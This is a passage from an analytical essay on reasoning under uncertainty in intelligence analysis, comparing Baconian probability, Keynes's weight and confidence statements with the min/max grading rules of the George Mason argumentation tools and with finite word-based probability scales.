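The first premise is hard to dispute. The second is somewhat overstated, because Bayesian updating handles three of the five without much trouble. A likelihood ratio close to 1 represents inconclusive evidence, a mix of ratios above and below 1 represents dissonant evidence, and the two numbers for the informant's hits and false reports represent credibility. Schum himself calls Bayes' rule a "marvellous device" for capturing the subtleties of evidence. Ambiguity is harder, because an analyst who treats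 each possible meaning of a message as a separate hypothesis must put a probability on every meaning, even with no idea which is right. According to Tecuci and colleagues, the Baconian theory has difficulty with ambiguity too.

Schum supports the third premise with a story. A team used Bayes' rule to give a hypothesis a probability of 0.997 and acted on it, but a different hypothesis was true and the result was a disaster. At the inquest, Schum has Cohen tell the team that they had in effect assumed a favourable answer to every question they never asked.

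A Bayesian would reject that description. If a person's probabilities are coherent, their current probability for a hypothesis equals the average of the probabilities they might reach after learning more, weighted by how likely each one is. The team gave the other hypotheses a total of only 0.003, so the chance that further answers would raise that total to 0.5 or more can be at most 0.003 / 0.5, or 0.6 percent. If the team thought there was a one in ten chance that the open questions would bring the favoured hypothesis down to 50 percent or lower, they should have given it no more than 95 percent. Bayes' rule allowed them to include the open questions in the calculation, and their mistake was to leave them out.

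But Schum is right that a reader cannot tell from a probability of 0.997 whether the team asked three questions or three hundred, so nobody could have detected the omission from the number alone. A separate record of completeness would have helped, and a Baconian grade can supply one, but only for questions that somebody has thought of. In Cohen's theory, the investigator's background knowledge determines which circumstances are relevant and how they rank. If the analyst thinks of two more ways the informant could go wrong and puts them at the end of the list, the grade goes from 4/6 to 4/8, although nothing about the informant has changed.

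The last step is the weakest. Even if two theories measure different things, it doesn't follow that an analyst should merge them into one scale. Schum concluded that an analyst would often need both a Bayesian and a Baconian statement, which supports reporting two results. He also recalled Cohen's remark that markets sell apples by number, by weight or by volume, and that each makes sense in certain situations. A seller can tell a customer both the weight and the number, but a single figure combining them would be useless. In 2013, Tecuci and colleagues mentioned MACE, a system for assessing human sources that includes both Baconian and Bayesian methods, but their own tools give each hypothesis one grade.

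### What the tools borrowed

The same words on a scale can stand for quite different things:

| | Cohen's theory | Fuzzy sets | George Mason tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a grade states | how many ordered tests a claim has passed | how well a thing fits a vague description | how probable a claim is, given the evidence |
| Lowest grade | not shown | does not fit at all | no support so far |
| "A and B" | the lower grade | the lower degree | the lower grade |
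| "A or B" | at least the higher grade | the higher degree | the higher grade |
| A claim and its denial | at most one is above zero | the degrees add up to 1 | each is graded on its own evidence, then balanced |

The first row matters most. Tecuci and colleagues wrote in 2013 that the analyst judges the posterior probability of a hypothesis given an item of evidence, and they called this "likeliness" to distinguish it from the likelihood in Bayes' rule. It is a Pascalian quantity expressed in words, not a count of tests.

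Cohen's reason for the minimum rule therefore doesn't apply to these tools. His rule works because the same list of tests applies to both parts of a combined claim, and the combination passes tests only as far down the list as its weaker part does. The tools have no such list. "Hakka has the expertise" and "Hakka has the funds" raise separate questions, and a grade of "likely" on each describes a probability, not a position on a shared list. The minimum rule may still be a reasonable shortcut for posterior probabilities, but its users would have to justify it as a shortcut.

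The rules alone do little to settle what a Baconian probability measures, because other theories use similar rules to measure different things. The economist G. L. S. Shackle had already proposed a measure with much the same structure in the late 1940s. It graded how surprised an investor would be by an outcome, and he meant it to replace probability in investment decisions. Didier Dubois and Henri Prade's measures of possibility and Wolfgang Spohn's ranking functions also have a similar structure. Each theory needs its own argument for why the rules suit what it measures.

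The balancing step is also hard to trace to Cohen. The 2013 example gives a positive grade to both a hypothesis and its denial. This need not break Cohen's rule about denials, because the two grades rest on different bodies of evidence. But Cohen would have had the analyst look at which tests the claim passes on all the evidence together. The designers added the step of balancing one grade against the other.

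The tools also lose some of the advantage described in the third premise. Suppose one analyst knows only that a member of Hakka has a chemistry degree, and grades the sect's expertise "likely". A second analyst also knows that the member worked in a laboratory, handled toxic compounds and has trained others. If each finding alone would make the expertise "likely", the maximum rule gives both analysts the same grade. A Baconian grade should be higher for the second analyst, who has asked more questions and received favourable answers.

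The lowest grade does keep its Baconian meaning, since "no support" in the 2013 scale is close to Cohen's zero. But when an assumption fills an empty branch, the final grade doesn't show that the branch is empty. Most of the Baconian information in these tools is therefore in the tree, where the empty branches list the unanswered questions.

### Keynes's weight

Another way to show that evidence is thin is to add a second statement beside the probability. The economist John Maynard Keynes had this idea long before Cohen, and called the second quantity the weight of an argument. In *The Collected Writings of John Maynard Keynes*, he explains that new evidence may raise or lower the probability of a conclusion, but "it will always increase its 'weight'". An analyst who knows nothing about a sect and one who has fifty reports for and fifty equally good reports against may both say 50 percent,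 but the second analyst's judgement has far more weight. Keynes used the distinction again in his *General Theory*. The abstract of *Keynesian Uncertainty and the Weight of Arguments* (1990) recalls his explanation there that by "very uncertain" he did not mean "very improbable".

Keynes did not find a general way to measure weight, and thought that people could compare the weights of two arguments only in some cases. According to Peden's *Imprecise Probability and the Measurement of Keynes's "Weight of Arguments"*, there is still no accepted method. Kyburg suggested measuring weight by how imprecise the probability is.

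It is also unclear whether weight means the amount of evidence or its completeness. *On Keynes's conception of the Weight of Evidence* holds that people consider completeness when they decide whether to stop collecting information, which requires some sense of how much they still don't know. On this reading, new evidence can lower the weight. A report that the sect has a foreign branch adds to the evidence, but it may also raise many questions that the analyst didn't know to ask. Cohen's theory answers the measurement problem by making the grade a position on a list, which the analyst must first draw up.

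### Confidence statements

A statement of analytic confidence, which Directive 203 separates from likelihood, is a second statement of this kind. Analysts have to explain the basis for their confidence, but, as the National Intelligence University points out, the directive doesn't define the levels. Most agencies settled on high, moderate and low but disagreed about the criteria.

Friedman and Zeckhauser (2013), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, report that estimates of the chance that Osama bin Laden was living in Abbottabad, Pakistan, in spring 2011 ranged from 30 or 40 percent to 95 percent. The president found the discussion confusing, even misleading. Such a spread could mean that the evidence was poor or that good analysts read the same evidence differently, and a single word such as "moderate" doesn't distinguish between the two.

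Friedman and Zeckhauser's *Analytic Confidence* (2017) separates three things that "confidence" can mean: the reliability of the available evidence, the range of reasonable opinion, and how much the estimate would respond to new information. These can vary independently. If someone has tossed a fair coin and covered it with a hand, everyone agrees that the probability of heads is 50 percent, and the evidence for that figure is excellent, but looking at the coin will change it to 0 or 100. An estimate that is likely to change soon can give a decision-maker a reason to wait, but unreliable evidence that nobody can improve does not.

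*Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2018) reports two experiments that tested these distinctions. Each of the three meanings had its own effect on how national security professionals judged high-stakes decisions. In the second experiment, people with no experience of assessing uncertainty could consistently tell the three apart when they made political forecasts. These results show that people can use the distinctions when someone draws them, but a report that says only "moderate confidence" leaves its readers without them.

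A confidence label also can't correct a wrong probability. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, analysed more than 60,000 judgements by national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. The officials were overwhelmingly overconfident in their probabilities and especially prone to false positives, though two minutes of training improved their performance significantly. If an analyst writes "moderate confidence" next to an inflated "almost certain", the reader still has to guess how much to lower the probability.

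In 2019 Tecuci and colleagues agreed that an analyst should assess both the probability of a hypothesis and the confidence in that probability. In their tools, the minimum rule already limits the grade according to the credibility of the sources, so if the analyst also states low confidence because a source is doubtful, a cautious reader will discount that source twice. The grade does not reflect how far reasonable analysts disagree or how soon new information could change the answer, so a confidence statement about those would add information.

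## Are the minimum and maximum rules coherent?

Grades are coherent if some probability function fits them all. A rule can produce coherent grades and still give bad answers, because many probability functions may fit the grades on the branches and the rule selects only one. The minimum and maximum rules usually produce coherent grades, but only because they assume that the branches of a tree overlap as much as possible, an assumption the analyst never gets a chance to reject.

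### Checking a set of grades

The Hakka tree includes the statements "the sect has the expertise" and "the sect has the funds". Hakka may have both, only the expertise, only the funds, or neither, which gives four cases. A probability function gives each case a non-negative number, and the four numbers add up to 1. Each grade limits these numbers. If the analyst calls the expertise "very likely" (80–95 percent in Co-Arg), the numbers for "both" and "only the expertise" must add up to between 0.80 and 0.95. The grades are coherent if at least one choice of the four numbers satisfies every limit.

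Suppose the analyst grades the expertise and the funds each "very likely" but the statement "Hakka has both" only "barely likely" (50–55 percent). The first two probabilities add up to at least 1.60. That sum counts the case of both twice, and its probability is at most 0.55, so subtracting it once leaves at least 1.05 for the probability that Hakka has expertise, funds or both. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the grades are incoherent. They would be coherent if the analyst had called the combination "likely", "more than likely" or "very likely". For example, "likely" allows 0.65 for both, 0.15 for expertise alone, 0.15 for funds alone and 0.05 for neither.

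The number of cases doubles with each added statement, so ten statements give up to 1,024 cases and thirty give more than a billion. A computer can easily check a small tree, but no known method is quick for every large one.

A tree that uses only the minimum and maximum rules is coherent as long as no two leaves exclude each other and every relevance is "certain", because a single probability function can reproduce every minimum and maximum in it. To construct that function, suppose a dial stops at a random point between 0 and 100, and each leaf is true when the dial stops below that leaf's percentage. Two leaves are then both true when the dial stops below the lower of their percentages, and at least one is true when it stops below the higher. But under this function Hakka's expertise, funds and material all depend on one dial, so whenever the least probable of them is present, the others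 are too.

### Scales without percentages

The 2013 version of TIACRITIS attached no percentages to its words, so a user could say that the grades only rank statements. Coherence then asks whether any probability function puts the statements in the same order. The Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti proposed conditions for this in 1931, which Regoli (1998), in *Comparative Probability Orderings*, states in a slightly weakened form:

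- Any two events are comparable, and the comparisons are transitive: if A is at least as probable as B, and B as C, then A is at least as probable as C.
- No event is less probable than an impossible one.
- If C excludes both A and B, then A is at least as probable as B exactly when "A or C" is at least as probable as "B or C".

All three hold for any probability function. In 1949 de Finetti conjectured the converse, that any ordering of finitely many events that meets such conditions agrees with some probability function. Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg refuted this in 1959. Snow (2005), in *Ordinal Subjective Foundations for Finite-domain Probability Agreement*, gives the four comparisons that do the damage. To put them in terms of the sect, suppose that exactly one of five members, V, W, X, Y and Z, is its chemist, and that an analyst makes these judgements:

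| More probable | Less probable |
|---|---|
| V, X or Y | W or Z |
| V or Z | X or Y |
| W or X | V or Y |
| Y | V or X |

All four judgements can belong to a complete ordering that meets de Finetti's conditions, but no probabilities can produce them. If the judgements came from probabilities, the left column would have to add up to more than the right. Both columns contain the same terms, with V, X and Y appearing twice in each and W and Z once in each, so their sums must be equal.

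The logician Dana Scott repaired the conjecture in 1964 by turning this count into a condition. An ordering fits a probability function if no list of its comparisons, at least one of them strict, has every elementary case appearing equally often on both sides. Snow gives a practical reason for the condition. Suppose the analyst must pick one statement from each pair, wants as many true picks as possible, and picks the left column. The analyst expects more of the picks than of the rejected statements to be true, but the two numbers will be equal whichever member is the chemist.

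The maximum rule conflicts with the third of de Finetti's conditions if two statements with the same grade count as equally probable. Suppose that the sect bought its chemicals from just one of three suppliers. The first and third have the same grade, and the second has a lower one. The maximum rule gives "first or third" and "second or third" the same grade, although the first supplier is more probable than the second. A user can avoid this conflict by saying that the same word only means the same rough region of probability, but then the words are bands again, even if nobody has written down their limits.

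### The limits on "and" and "or"

Every case in which A and B are both true is a case in which A is true, so P(A and B) can't exceed P(A), and for the same reason it can't exceed P(B). For the lower limit, start from P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B). The left side is at most 1, so P(A and B) is at least P(A) + P(B) − 1, and it is never below zero:

max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B))

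The same equation gives the limits for "or":

max(P(A), P(B)) ≤ P(A or B) ≤ min(1, P(A) + P(B))

The minimum rule therefore always returns the highest probability that "A and B" could have, and the maximum rule always returns the lowest that "A or B" could have. Wise and Henrion (2013), in *A Framework for Comparing Uncertain Inference Systems to Probability*, a paper that first appeared in 1986, describe both rules as probability calculations that assume the greatest possible correlation. With two statements at 60 percent each, the choice of assumption makes a large difference:

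| How A and B are related | P(A and B) | P(A or B) |
|---|---|---|
| as little overlap as possible | 20% | 100% |
| independent | 36% | 84% |
| as much overlap as possible (the minimum and maximum rules) | 60% | 60% |

The possible error shrinks towards the ends of the scale. Two statements at 95 percent have a joint probability of at least 90 percent. Wise and Henrion note that the range is widest for probabilities near 50 percent. The grades "barely likely" and "likely" cover that region.

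The minimum rule assumes a particular correlation between two branches, and a more extreme one than independence does. Analysts rarely know the correlation, but that is a weak reason to prefer the minimum rule to independence. Wise and Henrion compared both with a method that adds as little information as possible to what the expert has stated. In their example of a rule with two conditions, the results under independence were very close to that method's, and those of the fuzzy rules were further away.

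In a tree that mixes "and" with "or", the minimum rule pushes the answer up and the maximum rule pushes it down, but these errors need not cancel. The Hakka tree consists mostly of "and" steps, so its errors push the answer up.

### Three "likely" branches

If the analyst grades Hakka's expertise, funds and production material each as "likely" (55–70 percent), and the three are independent, the probability of having all three lies between 0.55³ and 0.70³, or 17 to 34 percent, but the minimum rule returns "likely". The correct grade would be "lacking support" on Co-Arg's scale. In Directive 203 it would be "unlikely", or "very unlikely" at the bottom of the range.

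Having the funds, the material and the expertise are probably not independent, because a sect that is serious about chemical weapons will look for all three together. Without any assumption about how they are related, the probability that the sect has all three could be anything from 0 to 70 percent. "Likely" is right for the combination only if the connection is very strong. If each branch has a probability of 60 percent, the analyst must believe that a sect with the expertise has at least a 92 percent chance of having both the funds and the material.

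The overstatement can also change which hypothesis the tool ranks first. Suppose the rival explanation, that Hakka runs an ordinary pesticide business, rests on one statement graded "barely likely". The tool ranks the weapons programme first because it is graded "likely". But if the three branches are independent, the pesticide business is more probable, at 50–55 percent against 17–34 percent. The tool gives the top-ranked hypothesis as its answer, so the reader would get the wrong conclusion.

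### Wallflower's report

The chain of custody for Wallflower's report is a longer example. In Tecuci and colleagues' 2013 diagram, it has five links but only four people, because Marsha both edits the translation and transmits it.

If all five links are graded "very likely" (80 to 95 percent), the minimum rule returns "very likely". But if the links are independent, the probability that all five hold is between 0.80⁵ and 0.95⁵, or 33 to 77 percent, which is below the "very likely" range. To reach 80 percent, each link would need a probability of nearly 96 percent, which is "almost certain". With twenty "very likely" links, the probability would be between 1 and 36 percent, but the rule would still return "very likely".

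Some of the links may well fail together. If Marsha is dishonest, both the editing and the transmission are suspect, and counting them as one link raises the range to 41–81 percent. The range also depends on what counts as a failure. It is more likely that the main point has survived than that nobody has altered anything, so an analyst who needs only the main point should grade each link on whether it preserved that point.

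The analyst can handle either kind of dependence without guessing at correlations, by grading how likely each link is to hold if the earlier ones did, such as how likely the translation is to be right if the recording is faithful. Multiplying these conditional probabilities gives the exact probability that every link holds, whether or not the links are independent. Horvitz, Heckerman and Langlotz, in *A Framework for Comparing Alternative Formalisms for Plausible Reasoning*, say that the minimum rule breaks the requirement that belief in "A and B" depend on belief in A and on belief in B given A. The rule uses only the separate beliefs in A and B, which in effect imposes the same dependence on every pair of statements.

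### The step from evidence to hypothesis

Inferential force raises a related problem, because the rule compares a plain probability, credibility, with a conditional one, relevance.

Suppose the report that a member of Hakka has a chemistry degree has a credibility of 0.6, and that Hakka has a 0.6 probability of having the expertise if the report is true. The minimum rule then gives a probability of 0.6 that Hakka has the expertise. The probability that the report is true and Hakka has the expertise is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Hakka might also have the expertise if the report is false, so the full probability is 0.36 + 0.4h, where h is the probability of expertise in that case. If h is 0.1, the full probability is 0.40. It is 0.6 only if h is also 0.6, but then Hakka would be just as likely to have the expertise without the degree as with it, and the report would not be evidence of the expertise.

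The tools have no place to enter h. Wise and Henrion list the values that various methods assume for it, which range from 0 to 1, and mention that experts supplied it separately for Prospector, an expert system from the 1970s. When the credibility is high, leaving out h makes little difference. At a credibility of 0.9 and a relevance of 0.6, the true probability with h at 0.1 is 0.55, which is still "likely".

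### When the minimum is exact

The minimum rule gives the exact probability when the least probable part implies all the others. The 2011 version of the caesium case comes close to this. To show that someone stole the canister with a panel truck, Tecuci and colleagues use a scenario in which the truck entered the company's premises, someone took the canister from its locker, someone loaded it into the truck, and the truck left with it. The last statement practically implies the other three, so the whole scenario is about as probable as the last statement.

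In such a case the combination adds nothing, because the analyst can't grade the last statement without knowing the answer. The grades must also be consistent with the implication. If the analyst grades "the truck left with the canister" higher than "the truck entered the premises", perhaps because one witness is better than another, at least one of the grades needs to change.

The maximum rule is exact when one of the alternatives covers all the others. For example, "the canister was stolen by an employee or by somebody" has the same probability as "the canister was stolen by somebody".

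### Why the two grades are not enough

No other rule that uses only the two grades would do better in general. If A is "the coin landed heads", with a probability of 50 percent, then "A and A" has a probability of 50 percent and "A and not-A" has a probability of zero. In both cases each part has a probability of 50 percent, so a rule that uses only those figures must give both combinations the same answer, which will be wrong for at least one of them.

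This example doesn't work on Co-Arg's scale, where 50 percent and zero both fall within "lacking support", but another one does. Suppose the caesium is in one of ten numbered canisters, each equally probable. "It is in one of canisters 1 to 6" has a probability of 60 percent, which is "likely", and so does "it is in one of canisters 5 to 10". Both are true only if the caesium is in canister 5 or 6, which has a probability of 20 percent, or "lacking support". But the first statement combined with itself is still "likely".

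Dubois and Prade (1994), in *Non-standard theories of uncertainty in knowledge representation and reasoning*, state that, in general, a scheme cannot do all three of the following: work out every grade from the grades of the parts, keep the laws of ordinary logic, and have more than two levels of uncertainty. To prove this for the minimum and maximum rules, suppose the grade of not-A also follows from the grade of A, and that A has a middle grade, neither the lowest nor the highest on the scale. "A and not-A" is impossible, so the lower of the two grades must be the lowest on the scale. A's grade isn't the lowest, so not-A's must be. "A or not-A" is certain, so the higher of the two grades must be the highest on the scale. A's grade isn't the highest, so not-A's must be. The grade of not-A can't be both, so there are no middle grades.

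Fuzzy logic avoids the contradiction by giving up some laws of ordinary logic, which makes sense for vague statements. But the question about Hakka is uncertain rather than vague. Dubois and Prade compare confusing the two to calling a bottle half full because you don't know whether it is full or empty.

The George Mason tools avoid the full contradiction in another way, by grading a denial on its own evidence. This does not affect the canister example, which involves no denial.

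### Three rivals, each "likely"

The missing canister might have been stolen, misplaced or used in a company project, and at most one of these can be the explanation. Suppose the analyst grades each of them "likely", and "likely" means at least 55 percent. For each explanation, the analyst should then be willing to pay 55 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if that explanation is true. The three tickets together cost $1.65, and at most one of them pays. The analyst therefore loses at least 65 cents, and the whole $1.65 if none is right. Probabilists call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book, and any incoherent set of betting prices allows one.

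People who read analysts' reports make decisions similar to those in the ticket example. A manager might assign one team to look for a thief, one to search the building and one to go through the project files, expecting each to have a better than even chance (0.55) of success. The manager therefore expects 1.65 successes on average, although at most one team can succeed.

Careful work can produce such grades. Taken alone, a forced lock may make theft "likely", a history of mislabelled shelves may do the same for misplacement, and a memo about a new project may do the same for use. The three judgements are consistent as long as each is conditional on a different item of evidence. They conflict only as final grades, which should each take account of all the evidence.

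The published method does not prevent this. The balancing step compares a hypothesis with its own denial, but not with its rivals. Three "likely" rivals would tie and produce no conclusion. But if theft is "very likely" and the other two are "likely", the program selects theft, even though the lower ends of the three bands add up to 1.90. In the 2011 case the grades do fit together, with theft "very likely", use in a project "very unlikely" and no evidence of misplacement. They fit because the company's vice president for operations gave evidence against a project, so the program did not have to enforce consistency.

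None of the automatic warnings that Boicu and colleagues describe for Co-Arg checks whether the grades of rival hypotheses are compatible. Such a check would be simple. Every Co-Arg grade above "lacking support" starts at 50 percent or higher, so at most one of several mutually exclusive hypotheses can have such a grade, unless two are tied at exactly 50 percent. Until a tool includes the check, an analyst can approximate it by entering each rival as an argument against the others, so that the balancing step takes the rivals into account.

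### Grades as support

A defender of the tools can reply that a grade is not meant to be a betting rate. Dubois and Prade argue that plausible reasoning is about what to believe rather than what to do, and that degrees of belief may differ from betting rates. People can know a great deal about a fair die and still be uncertain how it will land, so their willingness to bet reveals little about how much they know. In 2019 Tecuci and colleagues defended the Baconian part of their method on the similar ground that it concerns how much evidence there is.

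Ranking by the maximum can also be rational. Snow shows that such a ranking can carry the same information as a probability function, for example one that gives five exclusive cases the probabilities 1/31, 2/31, 4/31, 8/31 and 16/31. Each case is more probable than all the less probable ones together, so after removing the cases two groups share, an analyst can compare the groups by looking only at the most probable member of each. This doesn't work for an analyst with three about equally plausible explanations for a missing canister, because any two of them together are more probable than the third.

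The maximum rule is exact for one measure and the minimum rule for another. Dubois and Prade describe a degree of possibility, which is how well a statement agrees with what is known, and a degree of certainty, which is high when the statement's denial is hardly possible. The possibility of "A or B" is the higher of the two possibilities, and the certainty of "A and B" is the lower of the two certainties, as in Cohen's theory. The tools apply both rules to a single grade, but neither measure follows both. The maximum rule fails for certainty, as it does for Cohen's grades in the lottery. The minimum rule fails for possibility, because before a coin toss heads and tails are both fully possible, but not together.

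This reading also doesn't explain how all three rivals can be "likely". If the grades are degrees of certainty, two incompatible statements can't both have a positive grade, just as a claim and its denial can't on Cohen's scale. If they are degrees of possibility, all three rivals can have high grades, but then "likely" means only that little counts against the hypothesis. Few readers of an intelligence report would take it that way, and neither do the designers, who use the grades to state how probable a claim is.

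If the grades measure support, the tools have to drop the percentages and the claim that a conclusion graded "likely" has a probability of 55–70 percent. They would still need fewer judgements than a Bayesian analysis and show which branch is weakest. Knowing the weakest branch is also useful if the grades measure probability, because a conclusion that needs all its branches is never more probable than the least probable of them. Where a tree has only "and" steps and each relevance is "certain", an analyst can therefore safely report the tool's "likely" as "at most likely". For a tree with only "or" steps, it would be "at least likely". Neither bound is safe for a tree that mixes the two kinds of step.

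The claim about bias also depends on whether the tool's values measure support or probability. Tecuci and colleagues' 2013 list of errors that do not directly apply to TIACRITIS includes errors in assessing the probability of a scenario. The classic error is to rate a story with several uncertain steps too highly by not allowing for the chance that each step fails. This criticism does not apply to a measure of support. But when a tool gives the top of the tree a percentage, as Co-Arg does, the minimum rule produces this error whenever the steps are independent.

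## Can Bayes' rule be run on a short list of ordered words?

The minimum and maximum rules replace both the numbers and the arithmetic of probability. An analyst could instead keep Bayes' rule and replace only the numbers, so that "very likely" times "very unlikely" gives another word from the same list. The rule multiplies P(E | H) by P(H) and divides by P(E), so both operations would have to be defined for words. Calculating P(E) also requires addition, to combine the cases where H is true with those where it is false, and a way to get from P(H) to P(not-H).

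Yang Xiang, Michael Beddoes and David Poole were building a program to help interpret EEG recordings, which trace the brain's electrical activity. The specialists they consulted claimed not to use numbers and described uncertainty with a small set of terms such as "likely" and "possibly". In *Can Uncertainty Management Be Realized in a Finite Totally Ordered Probability Algebra?*, Xiang, Beddoes and Poole (1989) investigated whether a program could reason in those terms. They wanted a finite list in which any two words could be compared, because a doctor has to act on the more probable diagnosis, and they wanted answers that a human expert would find reasonable.

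### Aleliunas's axioms

Their starting point was a theory by Romas Aleliunas, who asked what could serve as probabilities besides numbers. Aleliunas (2013), in *A Summary of A New Normative Theory of Probabilistic Logic*, which first appeared in 1988, treats the values as marks that have no meaning apart from their order and the rules for combining them. In plain terms, the main axioms are:

- The values have an order, although some pairs may not be comparable.
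- Logically equivalent statements have the same value.
- The value of a denial depends only on the value of the statement, and never rises when that value rises.
- The value of "A and B" depends only on the value of A and the value of B given A. It never falls when either of them rises, and it is zero only if one of them is zero.
- The value of A lies between its value if B is true and its value if B is false.
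- Whatever values someone wants to give to A, to B given A, and to C given both, at least one legitimate assignment has them.

Aleliunas left out the rule that the probabilities of mutually exclusive statements add, because that rule essentially forces the values to be numbers. One model that satisfies the axioms starts with just two marks, LIKELY and UNLIKELY, and creates a new value whenever a multiplication or division requires one. So the list doesn't stay short, and most of its values have no English name.

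Aleliunas also proved that the values have to behave like ordinary numbers between 0 and 1 exactly when every two values are comparable and any value below certainty, multiplied by itself enough times, drops below any given value above zero. A short list can't meet the second condition, because its lowest non-zero word, multiplied by itself, can't rise or become zero, so it stays the same.

### Sixty-four ways to multiply nine words

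Xiang and colleagues worked out every finite, fully ordered scale that satisfies the axioms. On all of them, negation reverses the order of the values. The scale in Directive 203 fits this pattern. With "impossible" and "certain" added at the ends, it has nine values, and if a statement is "likely", its denial is "unlikely". Co-Arg's one-sided scale does not fit the pattern.

The rules allow some choice in how values multiply. A value may stay the same when multiplied by itself, and multiplying such a value by any other gives the lower of the two. "Certain", "impossible" and the lowest non-zero value always behave this way. On a scale of n values, each of the other n − 3 may or may not, and choosing which ones do determines the whole multiplication table. There are therefore exactly 2^(n−3) legal tables, or 64 for the nine-word scale.

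If every value stays the same when multiplied by itself, the product of two values is the lower one (the minimum rule). If only the three compulsory values do, multiplication adds the two values' steps down from "certain", stopping at the lowest non-zero value (the step rule). The other 62 tables mix the two rules. "Likely" is three steps down on the nine-word scale, so under the step rule "likely" times "likely" is six steps down, or "very unlikely". The minimum rule gives "likely". With the directive's bands, the true product is between 30 and 64 percent, so the step rule's answer is far too low and the minimum rule's is usually too high.

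### Division

Bayes' rule also needs division, which causes the most trouble. In the directive's words, the invented figures make it "very unlikely" (10 percent) that a sect is armed, "very likely" (90 percent) that an armed sect has a chemist, and "very unlikely" (10 percent) that an unarmed sect has one. The table shows the calculation in numbers and on the two extreme versions of the scale.

| Quantity | Numbers | Minimum rule | Step rule |
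|---|---|---|---|
| armed, with a chemist | 9% | very unlikely | almost no chance |
| unarmed, with a chemist | 9% | very unlikely | almost no chance |
| has a chemist | 18% | very unlikely | very unlikely or unlikely |
| armed, given a chemist | 50% | anything from very unlikely to certain | anything from almost no chance to almost certain |

The last line of the minimum column requires a value that, multiplied by "very unlikely", gives "very unlikely". Under the minimum rule, every value from "very unlikely" upwards does. Xiang and colleagues call this defect ambiguity-generation. The addition in the third line can also produce a range. The axioms include no addition, so the program has to build it from the identity x + y = 1 − (1 − x) × (1 − y / (1 − x)), which contains a division.

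The other defect is denominator-indifference. When the minimum rule divides a lower value by a higher one, the result is the lower value, whatever the higher one was. Suppose 3 percent of sects are armed and have a chemist, which counts as "almost no chance". If 6 percent of all sects have a chemist, half of those are armed. If 90 percent have one, about 3 percent of those are armed. In both cases, the minimum rule gives "almost no chance" that a sect with a chemist is armed.

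Xiang and colleagues counted how often each defect occurs in the division tables. Every legal table of a given size has the same amount of ambiguity. Relative to the size of the table, ambiguity is (n − 2)/(n + 2) for a scale of n values, so it rises from 0.6 with eight values to 0.82 with twenty. The researchers also proved that the number of divisions that ignore the denominator and the number of products that fall below both of the values multiplied always add up to (n − 2)(n − 3)/2. A designer who reduces the first number therefore increases the second. Results then slide more quickly to the values where division returns a range, so reducing indifference increases the ambiguity in calculations. How often a calculation reaches those values depends on the calculation, so they also ran a test.

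### The fire alarm

In the test, smoke and an alarm may each indicate a fire in a building. Smoke can have other causes, and someone may tamper with the alarm. Xiang and colleagues placed each probability on an eight-value scale that runs down from "certain".

| Event | Probability | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| fire | 0.01 | 6th |
| tampering | 0.02 | 6th |
| smoke, if there is a fire | 0.9 | 2nd |
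| smoke, if there is no fire | 0.01 | 6th |
| alarm, if there is a fire and no tampering | 0.99 | 2nd |
| alarm, if there is tampering and no fire | 0.85 | 2nd |
| alarm, if there are both | 0.5 | 4th |
| alarm, if there is neither | 0.0001 | 7th |

With numbers, the probability of fire is 0.48 given smoke, 0.37 given the alarm, and 0.98 given both. Tampering explains an alarm but not smoke, so the two signs together are strong evidence of fire.

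An eight-value scale has 32 legal multiplication tables, and Xiang and colleagues ran the fire example on all of them. In 8 tables, the probability of fire was the sixth value given smoke, the alarm or both, the same as before any evidence. Another 16 gave identical ranges in all three cases. The remaining 8 gave a range covering at least half the scale when both signs were present. In one of these, the last step divides the fifth value by itself, which gives anything from the fourth value to "certain". No table gave a usable increase in the probability of fire when the second sign was added.

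Finding the probability of fire given both signs takes 19 multiplications, 9 divisions and 14 denials, so it is hard to choose starting values that keep every intermediate result away from the bad parts of the table. Xiang and colleagues tried other starting values, though not systematically, and got basically the same results. Reasoning from causes to effects went slightly better because it doesn't need Bayes' rule, and some tables correctly made an alarm more probable than smoke after tampering.

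Instead of dividing by P(E), an analyst might compare "fire, smoke and alarm" directly with "no fire, smoke and alarm". Their numerical probabilities are about 0.0088 and 0.00017, a ratio of about 52 to 1. On the word scale, both get the same value, the sixth under the minimum rule and the seventh under the step rule, so a scale this short can lose the difference even before any division.

Xiang and colleagues conjectured that no useful scheme for managing uncertainty can work on a finite scale. One small example on one size of scale can't establish that, but the sect example fails in the same way on a nine-word scale, and the counts of the two defects hold for scales of every size. *A Symbolic Approach to Reasoning with Linguistic Quantifiers* (2013), originally from 1992, assigns a numerical interval to each word and describes problems in developing a rule based on Bayes' theorem.

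### Why the George Mason tools do not divide

The George Mason tools use the multiplication that is most prone to denominator-indifference, but they never divide. The relevance the analyst enters is already the final probability that Bayes' rule would calculate, so the analyst has to allow mentally for the rarity of chemical weapons and for the many harmless sects that employ chemists.

The defects of the 32 tables are therefore not defects of TIACRITIS or Co-Arg, but they do mean that the designers could not have improved the tools simply by asking for likelihoods and running Bayes' rule on the existing grades. The tools also depart from Aleliunas's axioms by grading a denial on its own evidence and by combining the grade of A with the grade of B, where the axioms use the grade of B given A.

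### Plus and minus signs

Other schemes keep the probabilistic logic but reach weaker conclusions. *Qualitative Probabilistic Networks for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Wellman, 2013), a paper from the 1980s, uses only the direction of each influence. A has a positive influence on B if, whatever else is true, B is at least as probable with A as without it. Each link in a network then needs only a plus, a minus, a zero or a question mark.

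Signs multiply along a chain, so a plus followed by a minus gives a minus. Two pluses give a plus because, if A affects C only through B, then P(C | A) = P(C | not-B) + P(B | A) × [P(C | B) − P(C | not-B)]. When B makes C more probable, the bracket is positive, so if A raises the probability of B, it also raises that of C. An influence also keeps its sign when the analyst reverses it. If having chemical weapons makes a sect more likely to recruit a chemist, then by Bayes' rule, learning that the sect has recruited one makes it more probable that it has the weapons, though the sign doesn't show by how much.

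Wellman applied the method to a patient who may have a disease, with a risky test and a treatment that has side effects. There are eight possible strategies, including absurd ones such as testing and then treating only if the result is negative. Signs alone eliminate five of them. The three left are to do nothing, to treat without testing, and to test and treat only if the result is positive, and choosing among them requires numbers.

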